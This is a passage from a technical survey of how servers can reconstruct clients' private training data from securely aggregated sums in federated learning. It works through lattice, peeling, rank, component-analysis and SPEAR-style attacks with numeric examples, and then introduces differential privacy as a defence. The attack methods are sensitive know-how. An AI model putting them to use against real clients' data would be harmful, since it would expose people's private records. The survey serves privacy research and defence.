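(zᵀa_1)x_1 + ... + (zᵀa_N)x_N = 0 (mod Q)

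Because z is short, the numbers zᵀa_i are small. If Q is large enough, small numbers can satisfy this equation only if they are all zero, so z is orthogonal to every a_i. The attacker then looks for short vectors orthogonal to all these z. Vectors of zeros and ones are unusually short, so the a_i tend to be among the vectors found, or to be sums and differences of them. Linear algebra then gives the x_i, though not their order.

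Li and colleagues used this to separate the training examples in a single client's gradient, not the clients in a sum. They recovered batches of ten images exactly, but assumed that each example contributes to each entry with weight 0 or 1, whereas the weights in a real gradient vary. They estimated a running time of roughly B^9 for a batch of B examples. If the server sees only a sum over N clients, this becomes N^9 B^9, which is a billion times longer for ten clients, so they recommend secure aggregation as a defence. Their estimate applies to the attacks known at the time and does not rule out faster ones.

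Structure in the hidden matrix can also make recovery possible. In *Breaking Privacy in Federated Clustering*, Yang, Luo and Li (2025) studied k-means, which sorts data points into k groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest group centre and moving the centres. Some protocols reveal each group's total after every pass. The hidden matrix then records which points were in which group, and earlier work had found the standard lattice attacks ineffective against it.

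Yang and colleagues noticed that most points stay in one group or move along the same path as others. Their attack guesses the paths from the totals that rise and fall, merges points with the same path, and checks whether the remaining equations isolate any unknown. It recovered at least one input exactly in 43% to 48% of runs on small synthetic datasets and in 77% of runs on a set of 400 face photographs. The researchers checked the results against the originals, which an attacker could not do, so an attacker might not know which runs had succeeded. The attack also benefits because data points, unlike gradients, do not change between passes.

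### Several sums in the same round

A lattice attack from September 2026 uses sums from a single round, which avoids the problem that gradients change between rounds. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, consider decentralised federated learning, which has no central server. Each client, or node, trains its own copy of the model and then uses secure aggregation to replace it with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' copies. Nodes have different neighbours, so a group of colluding nodes obtains several different averages of the honest nodes' models in one round.

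The colluders follow the protocol and pool what they see. They subtract their own contributions, which leaves

Y = WX

where X holds the honest nodes' models and W the hidden weights. A colluder with only one honest neighbour can work out that neighbour's model directly. The lattice attack is for the rest of the network, the core. The weights are fractions with a known common denominator, so scaling turns them into small whole numbers, and an extended version of the hidden subset sum attack applies.

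There must be at least as many colluders as honest nodes in the core. Each row of the table gives the results of 100 trials on random networks. A trial succeeded if the attack's list of candidate columns included every true column of W.

| Colluding nodes | Honest nodes | Successful trials | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 98% | 1,497 |
| 7 | 3 | 92% | 88 |
| 8 | 2 | 100% | 18 |
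| 14 | 6 | 72% | 4,053 |
| 16 | 4 | 97% | 328 |

The attacker still has to choose the right columns from the list, which depends on knowing something about the network. Yu and colleagues give details for ten trials with six colluders, nine of which succeeded. When the colluders knew who their neighbours were, between 1 and 100 possible versions of W remained, and only one trial gave a unique answer. When they did not know how many neighbours they had, at least 22,000 versions remained. With seven colluders who knew their neighbours, seven of nine successful trials gave a unique answer. Some wrong versions still produced recognisable images, so an attacker may learn something without finding the right one. Even with the right version, the attacker may not be able to tell which model belongs to which node.

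The attack recovers exact updates only in the first round, when all nodes start from the same known model. In later rounds it recovers the honest nodes' models after training, but the colluders don't know the models those nodes started from, so they can't calculate the updates. The attack also gets slower as the number of honest nodes grows, although sparse networks of 100 or 200 nodes mostly broke up into cores of ten or fewer.

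The attack worked as well with numbers rounded to eight decimal places as with exact numbers, but not with numbers rounded to four. Adding random noise to the averages stopped it. The standard version found no true columns, and a version designed for noisy data found 25% to 50% of them, too few to complete the attack.

An attacker can still separate the nodes' models if each node adds noise to its own model before the averaging, because the averages are exact combinations of the noisy models. The attacker recovers those noisy models, and how much the attacker learns from them depends on the amount of noise. Fresh noise in each round does make attacks that combine rounds harder, as would any other change in the updates.

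## The same clients answering several versions of the model

Linear algebra cannot separate the gradients of hospitals that train together from start to finish, because every sum includes all of them. It also works less well when gradients change between rounds, as theirs do. But each hospital's gradients all come from the same data. If that data stays fixed, a server that knows the loss function can write every sum as an equation in the data and try to solve for it.

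### Two clients and two rounds

Hartmann and West give a small example in an appendix. Two clients hold one positive number each, x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 2, and the model has a single parameter w. The loss is

L(w, x) = e^(wx)/x − w

and its gradient with respect to w is e^(wx) − 1. The server knows this formula and the number of clients, but not the two numbers. It sends out w = −1 in one round and w = 1 in the next.

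| w | Client 1's gradient | Client 2's gradient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.632 | −0.865 | −1.497 |
| 1 | 1.718 | 6.389 | 8.107 |

Adding 2 to each sum cancels the two −1s. With a = e^(x_1) and b = e^(x_2), the server has

a + b = 10.107

1/a + 1/b = 0.5032

Dividing the first equation by the second gives ab = 20.086. Two numbers with this sum and this product are the roots of

t² − 10.107t + 20.086 = 0

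which are 2.718 and 7.389. Their natural logarithms are 1 and 2, the clients' private numbers.

The server does not have to cheat to get these two sums. Under the ordinary update rule, the step from w = −1 leads to

−1 − (η/2) · (−1.497)

which equals 1 if the learning rate η is about 2.67. That rate is too high for good training, since the best value of w is 0 and the next step would land at −9.8. A more sensible rate of 0.5 moves w from −1 to −0.63, and the server can use those two sums just as well, although it has to solve the equations numerically. Any two different non-zero values of w are enough. The first sum fixes the total of e^(wx_1) and e^(wx_2), and the second then changes steadily in one direction as those two terms move apart, so only one pair of numbers fits both.

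Clients round their gradients before masking them, which makes the server's results less precise. If they round to two decimal places, the server calculates 0.98 and 2.01 from the models −1 and 1, and 0.95 and 2.09 from −1 and −0.63. Models close together give nearly the same equation twice, so small rounding errors change the results more.

### More than two clients

The method extends to n clients and n rounds. Write a_i for e^(x_i). If the server sends out w = 1, 2, ..., n, client i's gradient at w = k is a_i^k − 1, so adding n to the sum gives the power sum

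p_k = a_1^k + a_2^k + ... + a_n^k

Newton's identities turn power sums into the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are the a_i. Let c_k be the sum of all products of k different a's, with c_0 = 1. In the form that *SIMD-Aware Homomorphic Compression and Application to Private Database Query* (2024) uses to compress encrypted query results, the identities are

k · c_k = c_(k−1) p_1 − c_(k−2) p_2 + c_(k−3) p_3 − ...

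with the last term containing p_k. The polynomial is t^n − c_1 t^(n−1) + c_2 t^(n−2) − ..., with alternating signs.

Suppose three clients hold 0.693, 1.099 and 1.609, which are the logarithms of 2, 3 and 5. The server receives the sums 7, 35 and 157, and adding 3 to each gives the power sums 10, 38 and 160. Then

c_1 = 10

c_2 = (10 · 10 − 38)/2 = 31

c_3 = (31 · 10 − 10 · 38 + 160)/3 = 30

and the polynomial t³ − 10t² + 31t − 30 has the roots 2, 3 and 5.

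Ordinary training would rarely pass through w = 1, 2 and 3, but with exact arithmetic, any n different non-zero values of w determine the list of numbers for this loss. With rounded sums, the method soon fails. Suppose ten clients have values of a of 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 2.0. An error of one billionth in the fifth power sum alone shifts the root at 1.5 by about 0.08, almost as far as the next root. The standard modulus of 2^32 leaves room for only about seven decimal places in that sum, so the rounding error is typically around a hundred times too large to recover the values. Rounding therefore accidentally protects ten clients with similar data, but a larger modulus with finer rounding would remove the protection.

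### Values without owners

In the example with two clients, the server learns that the numbers are 1 and 2 but not which client holds which. Swapping the numbers between the clients leaves the sum unchanged at every w, so further rounds with the same clients cannot reveal who holds which number. *Secrecy without one-way functions* (2013) describes the same effect for parties who jointly compute sums of powers of their private numbers. According to the paper, some parties may be able to recover the numbers, but the symmetry of the sums hides who holds them. A single round without one of the clients would break the symmetry. Outside knowledge, such as which hospital treats older patients, might also break it.

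When each client holds several records, the server may be able to recover the records without learning which client holds which. Suppose client 1 holds the numbers 1 and 4, client 2 holds 2 and 3, and each client adds up the gradients of its two records. The server receives only the total over all four records. After four rounds it can recover the list 1, 2, 3, 4, but there are six ways to divide those numbers equally between the two clients, and all of them produce the same totals. The server has all the training data but cannot calculate either client's gradient. A defence that prevents disaggregation may therefore still leave the data exposed.

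### A loss that reveals only totals

Linear regression with squared loss behaves very differently. Suppose each record consists of a feature q and a target y, and the model predicts y as qw. The loss on one record is (qw − y)²/2, and client i's gradient is

A_i w − b_i

where A_i is the total of q² over the client's records and b_i is the total of qy. The clients' gradients add up to

(A_1 + ... + A_n) w − (b_1 + ... + b_n)

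As w varies, this sum traces a straight line, so two rounds with different values of w are enough to determine the line. The server learns only the total of the A_i and the total of the b_i, and further rounds add no information.

The table shows two pairs of clients, with one record each, that no version of the model can tell apart.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Gradients | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
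| First pair | q = 1, y = 5 | q = 7, y = 5 | w − 5 and 49w − 35 | 50w − 40 |
| Second pair | q = 5, y = 7 | q = 5, y = 1 | 25w − 35 and 25w − 5 | 50w − 40 |

The total loss is the same for both pairs, 25w² − 40w + 25, so reporting it to the server would not help either.

These pairs are only two members of an endless family. With several features, w is a vector. Let the rows of a matrix Q be the records of all the clients together, and let the vector y hold their targets. The sum of the gradients is then

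QᵀQw − Qᵀy

A rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I. Replacing Q with RQ and y with Ry mixes the records but doesn't change the sum, because (RQ)ᵀ(RQ) = QᵀRᵀRQ = QᵀQ and, in the same way, (RQ)ᵀ(Ry) = Qᵀy. The second pair in the table is a rotation of the first. For example, its first feature is 0.8 · 1 + 0.6 · 7 = 5, and its first target is 0.8 · 5 + 0.6 · 5 = 7.

The server also needs only the totals to fit the model. In *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression* (Alsulaimawi, 2026), which uses linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, each client sends its own A_i and b_i once. The server adds them up and solves for the same model it would have obtained from the pooled data, whichever client holds which record. *Secure Regression on Distributed Databases* (Karr, Lin and colleagues, 2004) had already proposed combining such local statistics by secure summation, so that only the totals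 become known. For this loss, many rounds of secure aggregation reveal no more than these totals do.

Here, as with any exact sum, if all clients but one collude, they can subtract their own values from the sums and learn the last client's A_i and b_i. In *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimization via Subspace Perturbation*, Li, Heusdens and Christensen (2020) treat what colluders can learn by such subtraction as a lower bound on the leakage of any exact method.

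### Why counting equations is not enough

With the exponential loss, the server had two equations in two unknowns and could solve them. Squared loss gives it one equation per round, but those after the first two add no new information.

Adding parameters does not necessarily let the server recover the clients' data. For example, a linear model may have 100 parameters, including an intercept, which is a constant added to every prediction. The intercept works like a feature that equals 1 in every record. Three clients with one record each then have 300 unknown numbers between them, 99 features and a target per client. The totals in QᵀQ and Qᵀy contain 5,150 separate numbers but still do not determine the data, because the server cannot rule out rotations that mix the three records while leaving the constant feature unchanged.

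The two losses differ in how w and the data combine. The exponential can be expanded as

e^(wx) − 1 = wx + w²x²/2 + w³x³/6 + ...

so the sum of the gradients contains the totals of x, x², x³ and so on, each multiplied by a different power of w. Every new w gives the server another combination of these totals, and n of the totals are enough to determine n numbers. With squared loss, the sum contains only the totals of q² and qy. More generally, suppose that a record's gradient has the form

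h_1(w) s_1 + h_2(w) s_2 + ... + h_m(w) s_m

where the s_j depend only on the record and the h_j only on w. The server can then never learn more than the m totals of the s_j, no matter how often it changes the model.

Those m totals may or may not be enough to recover the data. The two pairs in the table stop being indistinguishable if the model has an intercept, because the server then also learns the total of q and the total of y. For the first pair it has

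q_1 + q_2 = 8

q_1² + q_2² = 50

which only 1 and 7 satisfy. The totals of y and qy then give both targets. Three records would be safe from this calculation, since the totals of q and q² cannot determine three numbers unless the server has extra information, for instance that they are all small whole numbers. In realistic linear regressions clients hold many records, so the totals leave a great deal open.

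### Several training steps per round

The argument about squared loss assumes that each client takes one training step per round. If clients take K steps with learning rate η instead, a client in the one-feature model without an intercept sends the update

((1 − ηA_i)^K − 1) · (w − b_i/A_i)

For K = 1 this expression is the gradient times −η, and the sum of the updates depends only on the totals. For larger K it also contains the powers A_i² through A_i^K, so the two pairs in the table give different sums. If the server sends out w = 0 and the clients take two steps with η = 0.01, the updates add up to 0.628 for the first pair and 0.700 for the second.

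With a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of steps, the sum of the updates is still a straight line in w, so the server again learns only two totals, though different ones from before. But training schedules often lower the learning rate over time. The totals of A_i, A_i² and the higher powers are multiplied by different powers of η, so the server can separate them using sums from enough different learning rates. If K is at least n, Newton's identities then give every client's A_i, with the same rounding problems as before. Local steps, which clients take to reduce communication, can therefore remove the protection that squared loss otherwise offers.

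### Observers who see more than the sum

*On the Privacy Bound of Distributed Optimization* (Li, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that leakage depends heavily on whether the problem is linear. In its analysis, however, linear regression is exposed and neural networks are better protected, which seems to contradict the result for sums.

The explanation is that their adversary sees more. In their decentralised setting, nodes exchange messages with their neighbours until all their models agree. To save computation, they encrypt only the first messages. The adversary reads everything sent afterwards and controls at least one neighbour of the node it is attacking. Once the models have converged, it can work out that node's own model at every iteration t, and the difference between the node's gradients at iterations t and t + 2. In linear regression this difference is

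A_i (w_i(t) − w_i(t+2))

where A_i is now a matrix and the adversary knows both models. With u parameters, u independent differences are enough to find A_i. A server that saw only sums could do the same algebra, but would get the total of the A_i instead of one node's matrix. In both settings linearity makes the equations easy to solve, and the outcome depends on whether they describe one node or the whole group.

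Li and colleagues simulated three nodes with five records each and a model with three parameters. The adversary could reconstruct a node's A_i from three differences between gradients, with negligible error if the algorithm ran for long enough. The term b_i, which contains the targets, cancels when the adversary subtracts one gradient from another, and A_i determines a node's records only up to a rotation. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they remark that the linear case reveals all private information.

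*Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. If a node holds a single record with features q, the difference between two of its gradients is c times q for the weights and c for the intercept, where c is a number. Dividing the weight difference by the intercept difference gives q exactly.

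The same division does less damage to a sum. For two clients, a server that compares two rounds would get

(c_1 q_1 + c_2 q_2)/(c_1 + c_2)

which is a point on the line through the two records. The numbers c_1 and c_2 depend on w, so another pair of rounds generally gives another point on that line. This step alone tells the server which line the records lie on, but not where they are on it. To find them, it would have to use the exact formula for c, as the server did with the exponential loss.

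For neural networks, the researchers ran experiments in which they reconstructed images from the differences between a node's successive gradients and from sums over groups of two, four or eight honest nodes. Differences from late in training gave poor images because gradients barely change once the model has converged. Larger groups gave worse images than smaller ones, and combining the differences with the sums brought no improvement. These tests used standard gradient inversion, which searches for data that fit the observations. This method gained little from the extra equations, but the equations may still determine the data.

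## What a single sum gives away

A server cannot recover arbitrary vectors from a single sum of them. If n clients each send a gradient with d entries, the server has d equations for n × d unknowns. It can guess any gradients for all but one client, and some vector for the last client will still give the correct sum.

However, gradients are not arbitrary vectors. A network with a million parameters turns a small photograph of about 3,000 numbers into a gradient with a million entries, and very few vectors of that length are the gradient of any photograph. So the data behind a sum can have far fewer unknowns than the gradients in it. In some layers, the server can recover part of the data by division.

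### Dividing one gradient by another

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the whole input. Neuron j has a vector of weights w_j and a single number b_j, its bias. For an input x it computes

z_j = w_j · x + b_j

and in many networks it then outputs z_j if that is positive and 0 otherwise. This cut-off is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

Let c_j be the rate at which the loss changes as z_j increases. A small increase in the bias raises z_j by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is c_j. A small increase in one weight raises z_j by that amount times the matching entry of x, so the gradient for the weights is c_j x. Hence, as in logistic regression,

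x = (gradient of the neuron's weights) / (gradient of its bias)

for any neuron whose c_j is not zero. If z_j is negative, the ReLU blocks the input, c_j is zero and the neuron reveals nothing about x.

In a sum, each neuron's two gradients are totals over all the examples. The same division then gives

(c_1j x_1 + c_2j x_2 + ... + c_Bj x_B) / (c_1j + c_2j + ... + c_Bj)

where B is the number of examples and c_ij belongs to example i. This is a weighted mix of the inputs, as Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, also derive. The weights add up to 1, but some may be negative, so the mix need not resemble any real example.

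The algebra is the same whether the B examples belong to one client or to many. If every client takes one training step and weights its gradient by its number of examples, the sum is proportional to the gradient of one large batch of all the clients' examples. Most researchers test their attacks on a single client's batch, but for this kind of training, the batch sizes they test also apply to the total number of examples in a sum.

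### A neuron that only one client activates

Suppose three clients each hold one record with two features, q_1 and q_2, and a target. The model has three neurons, and its prediction is the total of their outputs. The loss is half the squared error, so c is the prediction minus the target for each neuron that the record activates, and zero for the others.

| Client | Record | Target | Neuron 1 (q_1 − 3) | Neuron 2 (q_1 − 1) | Neuron 3 (q_2) | Prediction | Error |
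|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The server sees only the summed gradients and divides them:

| Neuron | Sum for the weights | Sum for the bias | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 2) | 2 | (5, 1) |
| 2 | (8, −1) | 1 | (8, −1) |
| 3 | (8, 11) | 4 | (2, 2.75) |

Only client 1's record activates neuron 1, so the first ratio is that record. The other two ratios are mixes.

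The server can now subtract what the record (5, 1) contributed to the sum. It runs the record through its own copy of the model and finds that it activates all three neurons, each with the error of 2 read from neuron 1's bias. The record therefore added (10, 2) to each neuron's weight gradient and 2 to its bias gradient. Subtracting these from neuron 2 leaves (−2, −3) and −1, and dividing the first by the second gives another record, (2, 3). Subtracting the contributions of both known records from neuron 3 leaves (0, 12) and 3, which give the last record, (0, 4). The server can then work out all three targets from the errors. The sum's nine entries were enough because the three gradients depend on only nine private numbers, whereas three arbitrary gradients would have 27 unknown entries.

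In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) base an attack on this procedure, which they call peeling. Subtracting a mix by mistake would spoil every later step, so the attack first tests each candidate by calculating the bias gradients it would produce under each possible label. It accepts the candidate only if one label fits. The attack is passive, so an honest-but-curious server can carry it out.

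They tried it on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer and random starting weights. The table shows the average share of examples it recovered.

| Data | 64 examples | 128 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
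| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Peeling needs some neurons that only one example activates. If each neuron responded to half of all examples at random, the chance that a given neuron responded to exactly one of 100 examples would be about 10^−28. With real data, however, some neurons respond weakly to the average image, and only unusual images activate them. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 61 examples over five passes (17, 18, 13, 10 and 3) before it stalled. The first examples it recovered were mostly unusual images, such as very dark ones, so a client whose data differ from everyone else's is at greater risk.

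Without the subtraction, an attacker could reach only the corners of the cloud of data points, meaning the examples that a flat boundary can separate from all the others. For several kinds of random data, Diana and colleagues prove that the share of examples at the corners tends to zero as the batch grows, and the effect is strongest for records with few features. The subtraction lets the attacker reach more examples because removing the corners turns some inner points into new corners.

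The results come from an untrained network and 64-bit arithmetic. Under secure aggregation, clients round their gradients, and each subtraction would carry the rounding errors into the next. Several local training steps would also limit the attack. The first layer's update is still a mix of the inputs, so division still exposes an example if it alone activates some neuron throughout those steps. But the server couldn't subtract that example elsewhere without knowing how the client's model changed between steps. A malicious server could instead alter the biases to isolate more examples, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered over 90% of batches of several hundred this way on many datasets.

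### Rank, and the rows of an embedding table

Even when no neuron singles out an example, the gradient of a fully connected layer has a simple structure. Arrange it as a matrix G with one row per neuron. A single example contributes a matrix whose rows are all multiples of x, so its rank is 1. The sum over B examples is

G = CX

where the rows of X are the examples and C holds the numbers c, with one row per neuron and one column per example. The rank of G is therefore at most B.

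This is the hidden participation record problem again, with neurons in place of rounds and examples in place of clients, except that the entries of C can be any numbers.

If there are fewer examples than neurons and features, the rank of G normally equals B, so the server learns how many examples are in the sum. The rows of G then span the same space as the examples, so each example is a combination of B known vectors. For 20 CIFAR-10 photographs of 3,072 numbers each, this cuts the unknowns from 61,440 to 400. The server cannot find those 400 numbers from the rank alone, because G = CX still holds if an invertible matrix mixes the rows of X and its inverse mixes the columns of C.

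Text is easier to recover, because the non-zero entries in a keyboard model's gradient show which words were typed. These entries come from the embedding table, which has one row of parameters for each word in the vocabulary. Looking up a word is the same as feeding a fully connected layer a vector with a 1 in that word's position and zeros elsewhere, so the other words' rows receive no gradient. A sum of gradients shows the words typed by all the clients, unless entries cancel exactly. The words are harder to identify if the model also uses the table to score possible next words, because every row then receives some gradient.

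The rows do not give the order of the words. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) describes an attack called DAGER that aims to recover the text itself. The attack uses both the low rank of some of a language model's gradients and the model's finite vocabulary.

### Unmixing by statistics

To choose among the possible matrices X, an attacker needs more information about C or the inputs. *Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses the statistics of the inputs. It compares the neurons to microphones at a party, each recording a different mix of the same voices.

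The attack uses independent component analysis, an established way to separate mixed signals. A mix of independent signals tends to be closer to a normal distribution than the signals themselves are. The attack therefore searches for a matrix U that makes the rows of UG as far from normal as possible, while keeping them different from one another. For photographs, it also favours smooth images.

The attack is passive and needs no sample of the clients' data. Kariyappa and colleagues ran it on fully connected networks and on VGG-16, a convolutional network for photographs, with batches of up to 1,024. Earlier methods mostly searched for images whose gradient matched the observed one, and the best of these had worked on batches of about 100 small CIFAR-10 images. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer comes after the convolutional layers, so the attack recovers that layer's inputs and then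 searches for images that would produce them.

The reconstructions are approximate, and Diana and colleagues point out that the images are very noisy in batches of more than 200. Kariyappa and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is "truly necessary", but their experiments support only the narrower claim that summing over hundreds of examples does not by itself make these gradients safe.

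### Unmixing by zeros

*SPEAR* (2024) describes a passive attack that recovers batches exactly by using the zeros in C. At the start of training, a ReLU blocks about half of all inputs, so about half of the entries of C are zero.

1. The server factors G into two matrices, L and R, where L has B columns. The true C equals LQ for some unknown B × B matrix Q.
2. It picks B − 1 rows of L at random and calculates the one direction q that is orthogonal to all of them. If some example is blocked at all B − 1 of those neurons, q is that example's column of Q, up to scale.
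3. It multiplies L by q. For a correct direction about half of the entries are zero, and for a wrong one almost none are.
4. Once it has B correct directions, the bias gradients give their scales. The server can then calculate X, and check it by computing the gradient that X would produce.

The random draws limit how large a batch can be recovered. For a batch of B examples, a draw succeeds with a probability of about B/2^(B−1), which is one in 670,000 when B is 25 and one in 11 trillion when B is 50. *SPEAR* recovered batches of up to about 25 ImageNet photographs, in around a minute each.

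*SPEAR++* (2025), also passive, replaces the random draws with an optimiser that moves step by step towards directions with many zeros. If it finds too few of these directions, it recovers only part of the batch. Sources disagree on how large a batch it can handle. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, say this line of work can recover batches of up to 200, while Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi put the limit at about 65 for a network with 1,000 neurons and report failure at 150.

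Both methods need an activation function that produces zeros, and they need fewer examples than input features. A photograph has thousands of features, but a medical or financial table may have only a few dozen columns.

### Unmixing with an affine constraint

Bouros and Liavas use the fact that the weights in each neuron's ratio add up to 1. With two examples, every ratio therefore lies on the line through them, and with three examples, on a plane. In general, the ratios lie in an affine subspace (a flat surface that need not pass through the origin) with one dimension fewer than the space given by the rank.

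Their passive attack estimates this surface for each fully connected layer. It then searches for images whose gradient matches the observed one, penalizing candidates that lie off the surface. The attack does not depend on zeros in C, so it also works with other activation functions, such as the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of blocking them.

The tests used trained three-layer networks, with five batches for each setting. The table compares one version of the attack against independent component analysis. The scores are LPIPS, which measures how different two images look and is 0 for identical images.

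| Data and activation | Attack | 16 images | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | Component analysis | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | Affine constraint | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, leaky ReLU | Component analysis | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, leaky ReLU | Affine constraint | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
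| Tiny-ImageNet, ReLU | Component analysis | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ReLU | Affine constraint | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The new attack did best with the leaky ReLU, where it still produced good images from batches of 128. With the ordinary ReLU on Tiny-ImageNet, ten or fewer neurons in the second layer were active, which was too few to estimate that layer's surface.

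The attacker does not need to know the exact number of images. When Bouros and Liavas used the attack to search for 32 images in a CIFAR-10 batch of 16, its score improved from 0.16 to 0.03 (lower is better). The search often finds the same image twice, so searching for extra images made it more likely to find all 16. They scored only the best 16 results, which assumes that an attacker can recognise and discard the bad ones.

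### Tests on sums over several clients

Few researchers have attacked sums over several clients directly. Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022) reported an early test in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*. Each client held 50 images of handwritten characters and took 100 training steps before sending its update. The passive attack simulated every client's training and adjusted its guesses until the simulated average matched the real one.

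The attack recovered 65.5% of the images from one client's update, 42.1% from an average over two clients and 29.7% from an average over four. The share falls as clients are added, but the number of exposed images rises, from about 33 to 42 to 59. The attack's input also included how many images of each character every client held. A server would have trouble obtaining those counts under secure aggregation, because it never sees any client's update on its own.

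In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) attacked vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The clients used low-rank adaptation, which freezes most of the model and trains only small added matrices, so their updates contain less information. The attack assumes that the server knows the labels and has an image generator trained on similar pictures.

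In the secure aggregation test, the server received the sum of four clients' updates on CIFAR-10. The table compares the results with those for a single client with the same total number of images. The scores are SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images.

| Images in the sum | One client | Four clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

How well the images were protected depended on how many were in the sum, as expected from the algebra when each client takes one step. Spreading the images over four clients made almost no difference.

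Badiya and colleagues describe their server as honest-but-curious, yet their attack requires the server to change the model. The server gives each layer trainable parameters that encode the position of every patch, and the gradients of these parameters help the attacker put the patches in the right place. The researchers argue that this is legitimate because clients can see the design and accuracy does not fall (97.8% against 97.7% on CIFAR-10). But Elkordy and colleagues' definition of an honest-but-curious server rules out redesigning the model to make an attack easier. Without the added parameters, the score for four clients with one image each fell from 0.59 to 0.13.

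### Records without names

As with the exponential loss, the server in the example with three neurons learns the records but not which client holds which. *SPEAR* likewise returns the examples in no particular order. If each client contributes one record, the server can separate the sum into individual gradients by recomputing each one from the recovered records. A recovered face can still identify a person. When Badiya and colleagues attacked updates computed on single celebrity photographs, the people in the reconstructions were recognisable.

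An attacker may also be unsure which reconstructions are right. Looking at a reconstructed photograph is often enough to tell, but Diana, Xu and colleagues show that a wrong row of a table can look as plausible as a true one. The exact methods avoid this problem because the attacker can check their results against the gradient.

Large sums are a more serious obstacle. A round with 10,000 phones contains at least 10,000 examples, while the largest batch in these passive attacks was 1,024. Once there are more examples than neurons or features, the rank of the gradient no longer narrows the search. This limit does not apply to the embedding table, so a rare word from one phone is still visible in the sum.

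## Differential privacy for one sum: definition, clipping and noise

A server that has every client's gradient except one can subtract them from the exact sum to recover the missing gradient. Differential privacy is designed to protect clients even in this worst case.

### The definition

Let D and D′ be neighbours, meaning two sets of client data that differ in only one client. Let M be the procedure that turns the data into what the server sees. M includes a random step, so the same data can produce different outputs. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

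P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The condition applies in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. The server would have drawn any given conclusion from the output with nearly the same probability if that client had not taken part.

The parameter ε limits how strong the evidence about a client in an output can be. If δ is zero, no output is more than e^ε times as likely with the client as without it. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can then multiply the odds of any suspicion about the client by at most e^ε, which is 2.72 at ε = 1. A server that is 50% sure that a client took part can become at most 73% sure, since e/(1 + e) = 0.73, and a 1% suspicion can rise to at most 2.7%. The 50% can rise to at most 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 99.995% at ε = 10.

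The parameter δ is a small allowance for outputs that break this limit by any amount. A procedure that publishes each client's gradient with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With a million clients and δ = 10^−5, it would expose about ten of them each time it ran. For procedures that can fail like this, *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) recommends a δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data. Gaussian noise does not fail this way, because the evidence an output gives about a client grows only gradually as outputs become rarer.

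### Whole clients and single records

The definition protects the unit by which D and D′ differ. Client-level privacy covers everything a client holds, which suits phones, since each phone usually belongs to one person. Record-level privacy covers a single record. It suits hospitals, where the aim is to protect each patient and the hospital's participation is often public. According to Hartmann and West, most of the literature considers only the weaker record-level guarantee.

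One person may account for several units. Someone with two phones counts as two clients. A patient with five records has a weaker guarantee than the stated one, and with δ = 0 the effective ε is five times as large. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, give the example of language models trained on web pages. One person's details can appear in many documents, so developers can often protect only single documents.

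Neighbours can also differ in two ways: one set may contain a client that the other lacks, or one client may be replaced by another. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) calls the first version unbounded differential privacy and the second bounded. The same noise gives a larger ε for replacement, so an ε is hard to interpret without knowing which version it refers to.

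### Clip, add up, add noise

Noise can hide a client only if there is a limit on how much that client can change the sum. Gradients have no natural limit, so the standard method imposes one:

1. Each client scales its gradient down if it is longer than a fixed bound C. The clipped gradient is g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖), where ‖g_i‖ is the length of g_i. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
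2. The clipped gradients are added up.
3. Each entry of the sum receives an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In vector notation the noise is N(0, σ²I).

The noise may come from the server, the clients or a third party. This choice affects whom the clients have to trust, but not the calculation for a single sum. The method works equally well for updates that combine several training steps, because a client can clip the total change before sending it.

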